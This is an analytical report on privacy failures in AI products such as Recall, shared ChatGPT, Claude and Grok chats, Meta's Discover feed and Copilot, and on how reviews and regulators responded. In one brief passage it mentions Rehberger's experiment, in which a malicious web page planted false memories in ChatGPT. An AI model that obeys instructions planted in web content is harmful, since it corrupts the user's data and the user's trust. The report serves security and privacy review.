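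Meta's later changes to its review process came after the feed, but they show where the process was heading. In October 2025 the company cut jobs in its risk organisation, which *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) attributes to advances in automation. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the reported number at more than 100. Meta's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) announced that the company was turning its privacy review into a wider programme "with AI at its core", and credited it with finding risks earlier and applying safeguards more consistently. This is Meta's assessment of its own system, and reviewers who find risks earlier could still overlook those that depend on how users interpret a button.

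### What the other companies' statements reveal

OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic have said much less about their reviews. Their public statements still give some idea of what their staff knew.

OpenAI's staff knew that the ChatGPT checkbox could put conversations into search results, because the text under the box said so. OpenAI also called the option a "short-lived experiment", which confirmed that the release was deliberate. The company at first defended the wording as clear enough, so at least some of its staff thought users would understand it. It has not said whether anyone tested this before the launch.

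Google had published instructions for keeping pages out of search results, but the Bard team released share links without following them. It seems that no step in Bard's launch made the team read those instructions.

In September 2025, Anthropic told a reporter that it was blocking search engines' crawlers, so it knew by then that shared Claude chats could appear in search results. Its staff had considered the risk and chosen a control that could not fully prevent it. Google listed Claude chats again ten months later. xAI did not immediately answer questions about Grok, so it is unclear whether anyone there had considered search engines.

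### How AI product teams do privacy work

Research on ordinary product teams offers some indirect evidence, although it does not cover these features. In *"I Don't Know If We're Doing Good. I Don't Know If We're Doing Bad"*, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people who develop consumer AI products. Participants mostly understood privacy as protection against a fixed set of known intrusions, and few knew of the AI-specific risks that researchers had described. They relied mainly on laws and company policies for guidance and had little motivation to do more than the minimum. Their tools generally did not help them with the AI-specific risks.

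Interviews record what people say about their work, and these 35 volunteers may not be typical. But Meta's account of its own process, *Privacy Progress*, also emphasizes compliance. It says that privacy lawyers advise on legal requirements during reviews, though it also mentions outside advisory groups for the most novel questions. A lawyer can confirm that a user must tap Post before a chat becomes public, but finding out what users think will happen when they tap it takes different expertise.

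In a later study, *Privy* (2025), Lee and colleagues built a tool that guides product staff through a privacy assessment. They gave 24 practitioners either a version with a language model or a plain template, and 13 independent privacy experts rated the resulting assessments highly, especially those made with the language model. This is some support for Harbath's view that AI can help, and it suggests that people without privacy training can do useful reviews if the questions are good. However, both groups had guidance, so the study does not show how well they would have done without it.

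Better questions may not be enough if staff are worse off for asking them. Allyn and Bond reported that Meta judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch products. At the hearing where Smith testified, a congressman quoted a former Microsoft employee who said that people were promoted for releasing "the new shiny thing" and not for fixing security bugs. Smith replied that every employee's review would now include security, and that it would determine a third of the individual performance element of senior executives' bonuses. He guessed that this element made up 15 or 20% of their cash pay. If so, security would determine about 5 to 7% of their cash pay.

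### Weighing the explanations

Secrecy explains the Recall failure better than it explains the others. Outside researchers found the unencrypted database within two weeks of the announcement, so an open test in early 2024 would very likely have exposed it before Microsoft took any orders. But openness doesn't guarantee that a problem will be found quickly. ChatGPT's search option was publicly available for about three months, and OpenAI's help page described it, before a reporter noticed its effects.

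Companies may also review experiments less strictly than finished products. OpenAI called its checkbox an experiment, and Microsoft called Recall a preview even when it planned to put it on every new Copilot+ PC. Neither has said that the label meant a lighter review, and the FTC's description of Meta's duty has no exception for trials. There is little evidence for this explanation beyond the companies' choice of words. If they do review experiments less strictly, that is a poor policy for anything that publishes conversations, because OpenAI could end its experiment in a day but couldn't delete the copies that other people had made.

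The most convincing explanation for the ChatGPT checkbox and the Discover feed is that reviewers checked where the data went but not what users understood. Both companies defended themselves by listing the user's actions: ticking a box, or tapping Share and then Post. Both features look safe on a data-flow diagram because nothing becomes public until the user acts. The interviews by Lee and colleagues fit this explanation, though they are indirect evidence. The explanation does not apply to Recall's database or Claude's conflicting instructions to Google, which were technical faults that a data-flow review should have found.

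The share-link failures also suggest that companies did not learn enough from one another. Bard chats appeared in Google search results in September 2023, and the cause was public within days. Nearly two years later, Grok's shared pages had the same fault. One reason may be that companies review a feature when they launch or change it, but do not automatically recheck a Share button that has worked for a year when a competitor makes a mistake with its own.

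Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. After Recall, everyone in the industry had reason to know that a readable record of someone's screen activity is very useful to malware. OpenAI later stored Chronicle's summaries in unencrypted files and warned users that other programs could read them. Its staff understood the risk and still released the feature, as a preview for a small group of subscribers.

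## What should a privacy review have caught before launch?

A competent review would probably have caught most of these faults, some with a test taking less than an hour. A Microsoft employee could have opened the first Recall database from an ordinary account. An Anthropic employee could have checked Claude's instructions for search engines against Google's published advice. The ChatGPT checkbox is a harder case because many people found its wording clear. The weakness Hagenah found in the rebuilt Recall is also a harder case.

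### What the GDPR asks for

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, the test for needing a DPIA is high risk to people, and three kinds of processing always meet it:

- automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects;
- large-scale processing of criminal records or special-category data, such as health information;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public place.

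Health information is the most relevant here. Mollaeefar and colleagues found about 33 health details in every 10,000 shared chats, so a service with a million shared chats could have around 3,300.

The company must assess the risks to everyone whose data it processes, so a friend whose message appears in a snapshot counts as much as the computer's owner. Where appropriate, it must also ask the people affected, or their representatives, for their views, though it may protect commercial secrets. Microsoft, for example, could have asked a domestic abuse charity about Recall under a confidentiality agreement. If the risk changes after launch, the company must check whether the processing still matches the assessment.

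These duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Microsoft could argue that it is not the controller of Recall's snapshots, because they stay on the user's computer and it never receives them. An employer that turned Recall on for its staff would find it much harder to argue this. But only Microsoft could change the design before launch, whoever has the legal duty.

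Article 25 of the GDPR requires protective defaults for how much data a company collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps it and who can access it. Making Recall opt-in meant it no longer collected snapshots by default, but did not address whether three months was a sensible default for keeping them.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* in October 2020. Under the guidelines, a company must examine design decisions that include layout and appearance, so the wording and position of a Share button belong in the review. The board also warned that data open to an indefinite number of people can spread further than intended, and mentioned search engines in particular.

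A common template for DPIAs came later, when the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) announced one in April 2026, with a public consultation until 9 June. The template has a separate heading for secondary uses of data, where a team building a memory feature could write down what else the assistant might do with a diagnosis.

### Looking for threats with LINDDUN

A DPIA needs a list of risks, and a team that writes down whatever comes to mind will miss some. LINDDUN, a method from the Belgian university KU Leuven, gives reviewers seven categories of privacy threat. They first draw a data flow diagram, which shows where information enters the product, where the product stores it and who receives it. Then they ask whether each kind of threat could arise at each point in the diagram.

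| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Someone connects separate facts about a person | A search of a screen archive brings up a clinic's website and a day off work |
| Identifying | Someone works out who the person is | A shared chat has no name but mentions a job title and a village |
| Non-repudiation | A person can no longer deny something | A snapshot proves that an employee opened a message |
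| Detecting | Someone learns that information exists without reading it | A search result lists the address of a chat about debts |
| Data disclosure | The product collects, keeps or shares too much | An archive keeps a message after the sender has deleted it |
| Unawareness | People do not know what happens to their data, or cannot influence it | A user thinks that Post means save |
| Non-compliance | The product departs from the law or good practice | A company keeps data longer than it needs |

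MDN's *Privacy threat modeling*, a guide for web developers, explains that security threat modelling protects systems and data from attackers, while privacy threat modelling looks for risks to the people who use the product. The difference matters for a feature such as Meta's Discover feed, where there was no attacker.

The Open University course page *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* says that most companies think mainly of data disclosure and non-compliance. A team that considered only those two could have approved Discover. If the team had also considered the unawareness category, it would have asked what users thought the Share button did.

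Working through every category can produce a long list of unlikely problems, so reviewers also need to rule threats out, for reasons that others can check. In an example from NIST, the US standards agency, a laboratory sends samples to a technician known for working on a particular disease. Linking is a real threat because anyone who knows the technician's speciality could link the samples to that disease. The reviewers dismiss unawareness because the person who gave the sample has consented and knows their options.

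### A review of a screen archive

Suppose that a team is reviewing a feature like Recall before anyone outside the company has seen it. The data flow is short:

screen → image and extracted text → archive on disk → search → results window

A privacy review of screen recall should start by listing everyone whose information might appear on the screen. The owner's opt-in does not cover the other people on that list, such as relatives in a group chat, colleagues on a video call, a customer whose insurance claim is open or a child whose school report has arrived by email.

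For the archive, the team asks whether malware running under the user's own account can read the files. A tester signs in with an ordinary account, finds the folder and tries to open the database. With the first version of Recall, this test would have shown within minutes that the files were readable. The obvious control is to encrypt the archive and release the keys only after a fresh fingerprint or face check.

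With that control, the weak point becomes the results window, which has to receive decrypted snapshots. The tester should assume that malware is already running when the owner signs in, and measure how many snapshots it can copy. If one sign-in exposes the whole archive, the team needs a further control, such as a protected window or a limit on how many snapshots each search can release.

An abusive partner is a different threat because they may know the PIN, or may have set up the computer and turned the archive on without telling its main user. Encryption does not stop someone who knows the PIN, and having the archive off by default does not help if the abuser turns it on. A permanent on-screen sign that recording is on would help the victim notice. A separate passcode for the archive would keep out a partner who knows the computer's PIN, unless the partner chose that passcode too. Some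 risk remains whatever the company does, and the review should record it.

Shortening the storage period reduces the harm from either threat. Instead of three months' worth of snapshots, a thief would get about 15,000 with a 30-day limit or 3,500 with a one-week limit. But at Recall's launch, Carolina Hernandez searched for a chat from about three weeks earlier, which a one-week limit would have deleted. Thirty days looks like a reasonable default for the purpose Microsoft advertised, with a longer period for people who ask for it.

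Reviewers also have to consider whether the feature needs to record everything. Recording only chosen apps would capture much less about other people, but Recall would lose some of its main attraction. A company could reasonably decide that recording everything is worth the risk, but it should decide before launch and write down why.

### A review of a share link

For a share link, the data flow continues after the information has left the company:

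chat → public copy → recipient → anyone the recipient tells → search engines → archives and datasets

The team first works out who can find the page. It makes a test chat, shares it, and reads the site's robots.txt file to see whether crawlers may fetch the page. It then requests the page and looks for a noindex directive in the HTML and the response headers. Southern did nearly all of this from outside Anthropic in July 2026. The team should also repeat the request posing as Google's crawler, as Southern did, because a server can respond differently to different visitors.

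The people at risk include some who have never used a chatbot. According to Southern, TechCrunch found Claude files with the names and phone numbers of primary school children. Whoever shared such a file may have understood what the button did, but the children's parents had no say. A warning when a chat seems to contain a phone number would catch some of these cases.

The review should next establish what users think will happen. With ChatGPT's checkbox, their expectations depended on how much they knew about web addresses and search engines. Willison thought the option harmed people who ticked it by accident far more than it helped the few who wanted it. Article 35 requires this judgement about necessity and proportionality, and OpenAI could have made it without writing any code.

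As a hypothetical example, if one million people each share one chat and 2% misread a setting that makes it public, the service publishes 20,000 conversations by mistake.

Teams often test wording, such as a button label, by showing it to five people and asking what they expect to happen. If a third of users misunderstand it, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the five will. If only 2% misunderstand it, which can still mean thousands of people, the chance is less than 10%, and the team would need to test about 150 people to raise it to 95%.

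The test works much better if the team asks five people who have chosen the option. Suppose that, besides the 20,000 who misread the setting, 5,000 people turn it on deliberately. Four-fifths of those who choose the option are then mistaken, so a group of five will almost certainly include at least one person who misread it. The team can find these people safely by running a trial in which the box does nothing. It asks everyone who ticks the box who they think will be able to read the chat, then tells them that the chat has not gone to search engines.

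Without an expiry date, a forgotten chat link stays open for years, which gives software more time to pass it on. A default of 30 days would suit someone who sends a partner a comparison of heating systems, since they probably need the link for only a few weeks. A person who posts a study guide could choose a longer period.

Finally, the team should delete the test chat and open its link in another browser to check whether the page is gone. It should also decide which employee will ask search engines and the Internet Archive to remove their copies. Nobody can recall a copy that an anonymous person has downloaded, so the controls before publication matter more than those after it.

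### A check for each type of failure

The table applies the same approach to the four causes of privacy failure and to incomplete deletion, which made several of the cases worse.

| Failure | Question that would reveal it | Cheapest test | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak storage | What can any program that the owner runs read? | Open the database as an ordinary user | Encryption, a fresh sign-in and a limit on what each sign-in releases |
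| Wrong publication controls | What will a search engine do with this page? | A crawler check of robots.txt, page code and headers | A noindex that the crawler can read, or a required sign-in |
| Misleading interface | Who does the user think will see this? | A comprehension test with five people who chose the option in a trial | Separate Send and Publish commands, with a preview |
| Reuse out of context | Would the user want this fact in this message? | Save ten sensitive facts for an invented person, then request 40 everyday messages | Separate memories for separate parts of life, and a question before using a sensitive fact |
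| Incomplete deletion | What is left after the user presses Delete? | Delete a test chat, then try its link and ask the assistant about it | One command that deletes the chat, its link and its memories |

The memory test has to be longer than the others because mistakes accumulate, as GPT-5's did in the CIMemories benchmark. A reviewer who asked the assistant for only one message would probably have seen nothing wrong.

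These tests can reveal faults, but a feature that passes them may still be unsafe. A database that an ordinary user cannot open may still be readable through another program, as happened with the rebuilt Recall.

### What the Dutch reviews of Copilot changed

Some of the best public evidence on whether reviews work comes from customers' assessments of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that searches a worker's emails and documents. SLM Rijk, the office that manages the Dutch government's large software suppliers, carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) of Copilot in 2024. So did SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research, with help from outside privacy experts.

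SLM Rijk found four high risks in Microsoft 365 Copilot, mostly because Microsoft had not explained clearly enough what it did with personal data. People could not fully use their right to see their data, and organisations could not make sure that the data was accurate. Organisations also had too little control over the data that Microsoft said it needed to run the service. SLM Rijk told government bodies in its memo of 18 December 2024, *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA*, that they could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the law, although small, controlled pilots could continue.

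The reviewers examined Copilot itself as well as Microsoft's documents. According to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*, the consultancy Privacy Company intercepted Copilot's network traffic for SURF and recorded 208 types of telemetry event, which are reports that software sends its maker about how it is used. The consultancy also tested Copilot's answers, and Copilot once suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles but gave the same article in the organisation's files as the reference for all five.

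Microsoft responded with a letter, which Belghmidi reproduces in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. Microsoft promised that by 4 April 2025 it would keep personal data in diagnostic records for no more than 18 months, with exceptions for security and legal needs. It also promised clearer descriptions of the data it collects, a guide to help people read the answers to their data requests, and discussions about accuracy. Microsoft says it finished this work early and that the changes benefit all its commercial customers (de Ranitz, *Microsoft Update*).

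By September 2025, Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) no longer rated any risk as high. It rated two as medium and nine as low. The medium risks were inaccurate personal data in Copilot's answers and the 18-month storage period, a concession from Microsoft that the reviewers still found insufficient. The low ratings depended on customers taking precautions, such as blocking Copilot's access to Bing. SURF stopped advising against Copilot and recommended caution instead.

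*DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) reports that the same two risks remained in May 2026. Kimmijser works for Microsoft and presents the result as confirmation that public bodies can use Copilot responsibly. Microsoft maintains that the product complies with the GDPR on both points.

Microsoft changed its practices because outside reviewers found specific problems. But SLM Rijk and SURF advise a whole government and most of a country's universities, so a negative report from them could cost Microsoft sales. The lower ratings also came nine months after the memo. People who tapped Share in the Meta AI app had no large customer to negotiate for them, and the product was already in use.

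The Dutch reviewers also warned customers that Copilot relies on an organisation's existing permissions, so it makes badly protected documents easier to find. IBD (2025), the information security service for Dutch municipalities, went further and wrote that Copilot could reach poorly restricted SharePoint documents even when the user lacked the necessary access. Given SLM Rijk's description, it is more likely that the system allows access the organisation never meant to give. Either way, the municipality has to correct the permissions, because Microsoft cannot know who should read each file.

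SLM Rijk also began assessing Copilot's effects on other fundamental rights, but stopped before finishing. The method did not suit a general-purpose assistant, which people can use for almost anything. A DPIA for a chatbot poses a similar difficulty because it must describe the purposes of the processing, and users decide many of those themselves.

### Can a tool help people who are not privacy specialists?

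Most product teams cannot spend months on a review. In the *Privy* study, Lee and colleagues gave people without privacy expertise only 25 minutes to identify three risks in an invented product and 15 minutes to propose solutions, with help from either a language model or a written template.

The invented products resembled some of the real ones. One was an assistant that listened to online meetings in the background and summarised them. The other let people choose the audience for a social media post by typing instructions such as "+friends in music groups, -relatives". A participant assessing the second product pointed out that a user might exclude a group without considering that others could pass the post on. Recipients can pass on a share link in the same way. Another participant wanted the meeting assistant to be obvious to everyone present, which would also be a good rule for a screen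 archive.

The privacy experts used a scale from 1 to 6 and did not know which version had produced each assessment. The language model's suggestions made a considerable difference:

| What the experts rated | With the language model | With the template |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the risks | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| Severity of the risks | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| Whether the plan would address the risks | 4.37 | 3.35 |

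A score of 4 means the expert slightly agreed with a favourable statement, and 3 means they slightly disagreed. So participants were better at finding risks than at fixing them. They were also rather confident in their own plans, rating them as effective for 78% of the risks. A team that writes its own assessment may need someone else to judge its solutions, even if its list of problems is good.

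Participants worried that the tool's suggestions might bias their thinking, or that a less experienced colleague would simply accept them. The tool also cannot make a manager care about privacy, and one participant expected their boss to say it was "not our first priority". The study measured the quality of written assessments, so it does not show that a product built after such a review would expose less.

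### How much of this is hindsight?

Faults look obvious once they have been in the news, but before launch a reviewer has a deadline and dozens of possible problems to consider, most of which will never happen. It is fairer to judge each review using only what was public before the launch, and to ask whether the reviewer could have got a definite answer.

A privacy review should clearly have caught the search engine faults. Google had published the relevant advice for years, as Southern notes, and xAI and Anthropic also had the example of Bard. A crawler check gives a yes-or-no result, so a reviewer would not have needed unusual foresight.

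A privacy review should also have caught that the Recall database was readable. Malware that steals files from the owner's account was common long before 2024, and Microsoft sells software to detect it. Recording by default was also hard to reconcile with the principle of data protection by default in Article 25 of the GDPR, regardless of who the controller was.

It is a little less clear that a review should have caught the problem with Discover. The EDPB advised in 2020 that information should have a clear meaning for its audience, but a reviewer could have believed that "Post" met that standard. A trial with ordinary users would probably have exposed the problem, because within weeks the posts showed that users were confused about the feed.

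The hindsight objection is strongest for the ChatGPT checkbox. A careful reviewer could have read the wording and approved it, and the usual small test might have found nothing. However, the trouble with Discover became widely known on 11 and 12 June 2025, and OpenAI kept the checkbox for another seven weeks. By then it had good reason to ask some users who had ticked it what they thought it did.

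Reviewers could have found other faults only by attacking the product. Microsoft described the results window in the rebuilt Recall as untrusted, so a reader might have suspected a weakness there, but Hagenah still had to write a program to show that malware could collect the archive through it. Similarly, a reviewer could have listed malicious web pages as a threat to ChatGPT, but finding out whether the assistant would obey one took an experiment like Rehberger's, which planted false memories.

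Finding the error that let Copilot summarise confidential emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders required testing each folder. A document review would have missed it, because the documents would have correctly stated that Microsoft intended the rule against summarising such emails to cover both folders. The tests also needed repeating after every relevant change, since the error may not have existed when the feature first passed review.

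Failures alone also cannot show how often a privacy review prevents a failure or raises a false alarm. Calculating those rates would require data on features that reviewers quietly stopped or corrected and on products that launched after a poor review and harmed nobody, and neither group appears in the news.

### What a review costs

The full assessments are long. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, reported that SURF's first assessment of Copilot ran to 213 pages and the update to 217. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), a Danish government assessment of the same product by Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, has 245 pages. Even when a central assessment exists, each organisation still needs its own, because it must consider how its staff will use the product.

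A company that gave every button change a review this long would release very little. But the crawler check takes minutes, and a short trial of a checkbox might take a week. It makes sense to require these quick tests for every feature that stores or publishes personal data, and to reserve penetration tests and long assessments for those that could do serious harm. A feature that can publish a conversation deserves more caution than a setting the company can reverse.

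Privacy controls can also make a product worse. An expired link breaks a forum post that is still useful, and a required sign-in keeps out a heating engineer who has no account. Stricter privacy instructions made GPT-5 leave out facts that its messages needed. One participant in the study by Lee and colleagues thought the product would lose its purpose if users had to define their own audience groups to reduce the risk. Article 25 partly allows for this by letting a company consider the cost of protective measures when it designs them.

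Starting with a small pilot can limit both the delay and the harm. For its trial of Copilot, the ICO (2024) drafted a DPIA that covered about 30 users, and planned to revise it before giving the assistant to more staff. A pilot of that size would be enough to find a readable database or a broken deletion command. It would probably miss a setting that one person in 50 misreads, so the company would need to check for such problems again as the number of users grew.

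## What have regulators and courts done?

Two European cases over AI chatbots ended without a penalty. Britain's regulator accepted Snap's risk assessment almost 15 months after the chatbot's launch, and an Italian court annulled a €15 million fine on OpenAI because the wrong country's authority had imposed it. Neither case settled whether a company breaks the law when users publish a chat by mistake. Regulators also questioned Microsoft about Recall, and a US investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic was under way in late 2026.

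### When is an exposure a "breach"?

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to its unauthorised disclosure or access. It can be accidental, so it doesn't require an attacker.

It is unclear whether the ChatGPT checkbox caused a data breach as the GDPR defines it. OpenAI could argue that no security failed because its software did what the user asked. A user who misread the label could argue that they never authorised strangers to read the chat. OpenAI probably has the better argument, but the checkbox could still be unlawful. The GDPR separately requires clear information and protective defaults, and a company can break those rules without a breach.

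The Claude chats that appeared in Google search results are a more borderline case. Anthropic had tried and failed to keep them out, but anyone with a link could already open them. A control clearly failed in the Copilot case, though the workers saw summaries of emails they had written themselves.

A researcher who shows that data could be stolen has found a vulnerability. The Recall data in Beaumont's test was Beaumont's own, so nobody suffered a breach. The two kinds of report work differently:

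| | Breach notice | Vulnerability report |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A security failure has affected personal data | Someone finds a weakness that an attacker could use |
| Sender | The organisation responsible for the data | Usually the researcher |
| Recipient | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | The product's maker |
| GDPR deadline | 72 hours after learning of the breach, where feasible | None |
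| Example | OpenAI's notice to Ireland, March 2023 | Hagenah's report to Microsoft, March 2026 |

An organisation need not notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If notification takes longer than 72 hours, the organisation must explain the delay.

If a criminal stole a Recall archive from an insurance company's laptop, the insurer would have to consider whether to report the theft. Theft from a home computer is different because the GDPR exempts people's purely personal or household activities. The law firm Shoosmiths' *A total Recall for data protection* says that the law applies only to work use. That is too broad, since the GDPR's preamble says that it still covers controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. But Microsoft could argue that it is neither, because it never receives the snapshots. If that argument succeeded, nobody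 would have a duty to report the theft of home archives, even if criminals stole thousands of them.

### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI explained the breach in unusual detail.

ChatGPT kept copies of user information in Redis, a program that makes data quick to retrieve. Its servers shared a pool of connections to Redis, which an open-source library managed. Suppose that Anna and Ben were both using ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the fault could mix up their data like this:

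1. The server asks Redis for Anna's data over one of the shared connections.
2. The server cancels the request before it has collected the answer.
3. The connection returns to the pool with Anna's answer still waiting.
4. The server uses the same connection for Ben's request and collects Anna's answer.
5. If the answer is the wrong type of data, Ben usually gets an error. If it is the right type, ChatGPT shows Ben Anna's data.

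The fault was already in the library, but a change OpenAI made to its server at 1 a.m. Pacific time caused many more cancelled requests. A user reported the problem at 7:50 a.m., according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision of Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy. The exposure lasted until about 10 a.m., and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline.

Besides chat titles, some users may have seen the first message of somebody else's new conversation. The fault could also reveal a paying subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, expiry date and the last four digits of the card number, but not the full number. Some confirmation emails with card details went to the wrong people, and other details could appear when a subscriber opened the subscription management page.

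OpenAI said the fault might have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during those nine hours. It believed the number whose details someone else actually saw was "extremely low". The company gave no figure for the chat titles. It added that some payment details might have leaked before 20 March, though it had not confirmed any cases.

OpenAI helped repair the library, searched its logs and wrote to the people affected. It also added a check that data from Redis belongs to the user who asked for it. Although OpenAI's account lacked the totals, subscribers could use it to work out whether they were at risk, and engineers elsewhere could check whether their own servers used the same library. By contrast, Anthropic did not explain in its July 2026 statements which of its instructions to search engines had failed.

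### Italy's fine on OpenAI

OpenAI notified Ireland's data protection authority on 23 March, within the 72-hour deadline. Italy's authority, the Garante, opened its case after reading about the fault in the press.

A company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the authority in that country, its lead authority, while a company without one answers to the authority in each country where it operates. OpenAI was setting up an Irish subsidiary and said it had assumed in good faith that the Irish authority would share the notice. But the subsidiary did not exist until 24 March, the day after the notice, and the Irish authority became OpenAI's lead authority only in February 2024.

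The case then lasted almost three years:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante temporarily restricts OpenAI's use of personal data from people in Italy |
| 11 April 2023 | It agrees to suspend the restriction if OpenAI meets nine conditions |
| 26 January 2024 | It formally accuses OpenAI of breaking the GDPR |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland becomes the lead authority |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million and orders a six-month public information campaign |
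| 21 March 2025 | A Rome court suspends the fine, provided that OpenAI guarantees the full amount |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the decision |

Although the March fault started the case, only €320,000 of the fine was for failing to notify Italy's regulator, the Garante. The Garante considered this violation minor because it involved at most 440 Italian users, and OpenAI had repaired the fault quickly and had at least told another regulator. Another €9 million was for failing to show a legal basis for training on personal data, for poor privacy information and for having no age checks. The remaining €5.68 million was for not properly carrying out an information campaign the Garante had ordered in 2023.

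The Garante had also argued that OpenAI, by writing to affected users, had in effect admitted that the risk was high. OpenAI replied that the letters were voluntary. The Garante's inference seems unwise, because it gives companies a reason not to warn users unless the law requires it.

The Rome court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) decided the case entirely on whether the Garante had the power to impose the fine. Under an EDPB opinion, if a company sets up its EU base during a case, the case moves to the new lead authority. The Garante said this applied only to continuing violations, and that it could still punish those that had ended before February 2024. The court found no legal basis for the distinction. Under that distinction, a regulator would have to judge the violation before it knew whether it had the power to do so, and several authorities might end up handling parts of one case. Other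 authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

The court accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened the case in January 2024 but held that it should have transferred the case the next month. The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law, so Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is misleading when it describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the ruling a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits, which is fairer because OpenAI no longer had to pay. The ruling does not mean that notifying Ireland alone was enough in March 2023.

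### Snap's My AI and the five assessments

The UK case depended on the quality of a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, used OpenAI's technology to build a chatbot called My AI. Snap began considering such a feature in January 2023, dated its first DPIA 24 February and launched the chatbot for paying subscribers three days later. All UK Snapchat users got access on 19 April.

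The ICO asked to see Snap's risk assessment for My AI. Snap at first declined, calling it a "live document", so the ICO issued a formal demand. By early June the ICO had four versions. Its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) records that all four rated the remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17 as high and marked it as "accepted". That age group made up about 35% of My AI's daily users before the wider launch. A company that finds a high remaining risk must consult the regulator before it starts processing the data, and Snap had not done so.

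On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice, which could have led to Snap being ordered to stop offering My AI in the UK until it produced an adequate assessment. The ICO stressed in *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) that its findings were provisional. Among other things, it thought Snap had not explained how it used personal data for advertising, how long it kept the data, or whether people might tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search box. Snap had also removed a warning against sharing confidential information without explaining why.

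Snap responded that the high rating was a mistake. A senior executive said the company had judged the risk to be medium, but someone had recorded it wrongly and nobody noticed as the error passed into later versions. The ICO accepted this but remarked that an important error had survived four versions of a process Snap called rigorous. Staff who missed the error four times were probably not using the document to decide whether My AI was safe to launch.

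Snap submitted a fifth data protection impact assessment on 22 November 2023. The assessment described step by step what data went to OpenAI and to Microsoft, which supplied advertisements, and assessed the risks to teenagers separately. On 21 May 2024 the regulator found this version compliant and closed the case without an enforcement notice or a final finding that the earlier versions had broken the law.

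Pressure from the regulator led Snap to do much more careful work. In the ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), executive director Stephen Almond called the investigation "a warning shot for industry". But the law requires the assessment before processing begins, and Snap produced an acceptable one almost nine months after launch. A company in a hurry might conclude that it can launch first and improve its assessment later if a regulator asks.

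My AI also had a memory feature that stored summaries of earlier conversations. Snap kept most conversation data until the user deleted it or closed the account. The ICO approved the description of these storage periods but did not decide whether they were lawful, so its decision offers little guidance on how long an assistant may store a user's diagnosis. It also declined to endorse Snap's prediction that people would be more cautious with My AI than with older services.

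### Questions to Microsoft about Recall

Regulators contacted Microsoft within two days of Recall's announcement, before Beaumont showed that its database could be stolen. Fortune (2024) reported on 22 May that the ICO had asked Microsoft what safeguards protected users' privacy. Ireland's data protection authority, Microsoft's main privacy regulator in the EU, told Fortune that it had also approached the company that morning.

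Both were requests for information, and neither was a finding that Recall was unlawful. Their effect on the product is hard to trace because Microsoft announced its first changes 16 days later, after researchers had published working attacks, and credited customer feedback. In June 2025, a year after the ICO's enquiries with Microsoft, its disclosure log listed a request for information about them (ICO, 2025).

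### The US investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which may include breaking a promise in a privacy policy. On 30 September, Deutscher (2026) covered reports that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer risks. On 15 October, Curi (2026) reported that the agency had sent both companies subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence.

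Privacy appears to be a small part of the FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency sought records including privacy policies and documents on safety incidents and the risks of AI acting on its own, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026).

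The FTC could use those records to compare what the companies promise about deletion, memory or shared chats with what their products do. For example, it could ask OpenAI why ChatGPT still repeated some personal details two days after researchers had deleted the chats and memories. But a request for privacy policies does not show that the agency suspects a violation, or that any of these features prompted the request.

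The agency has a more direct route with Meta. It could start investigating the Discover feed by asking for the privacy review that the company's 2020 settlement required.
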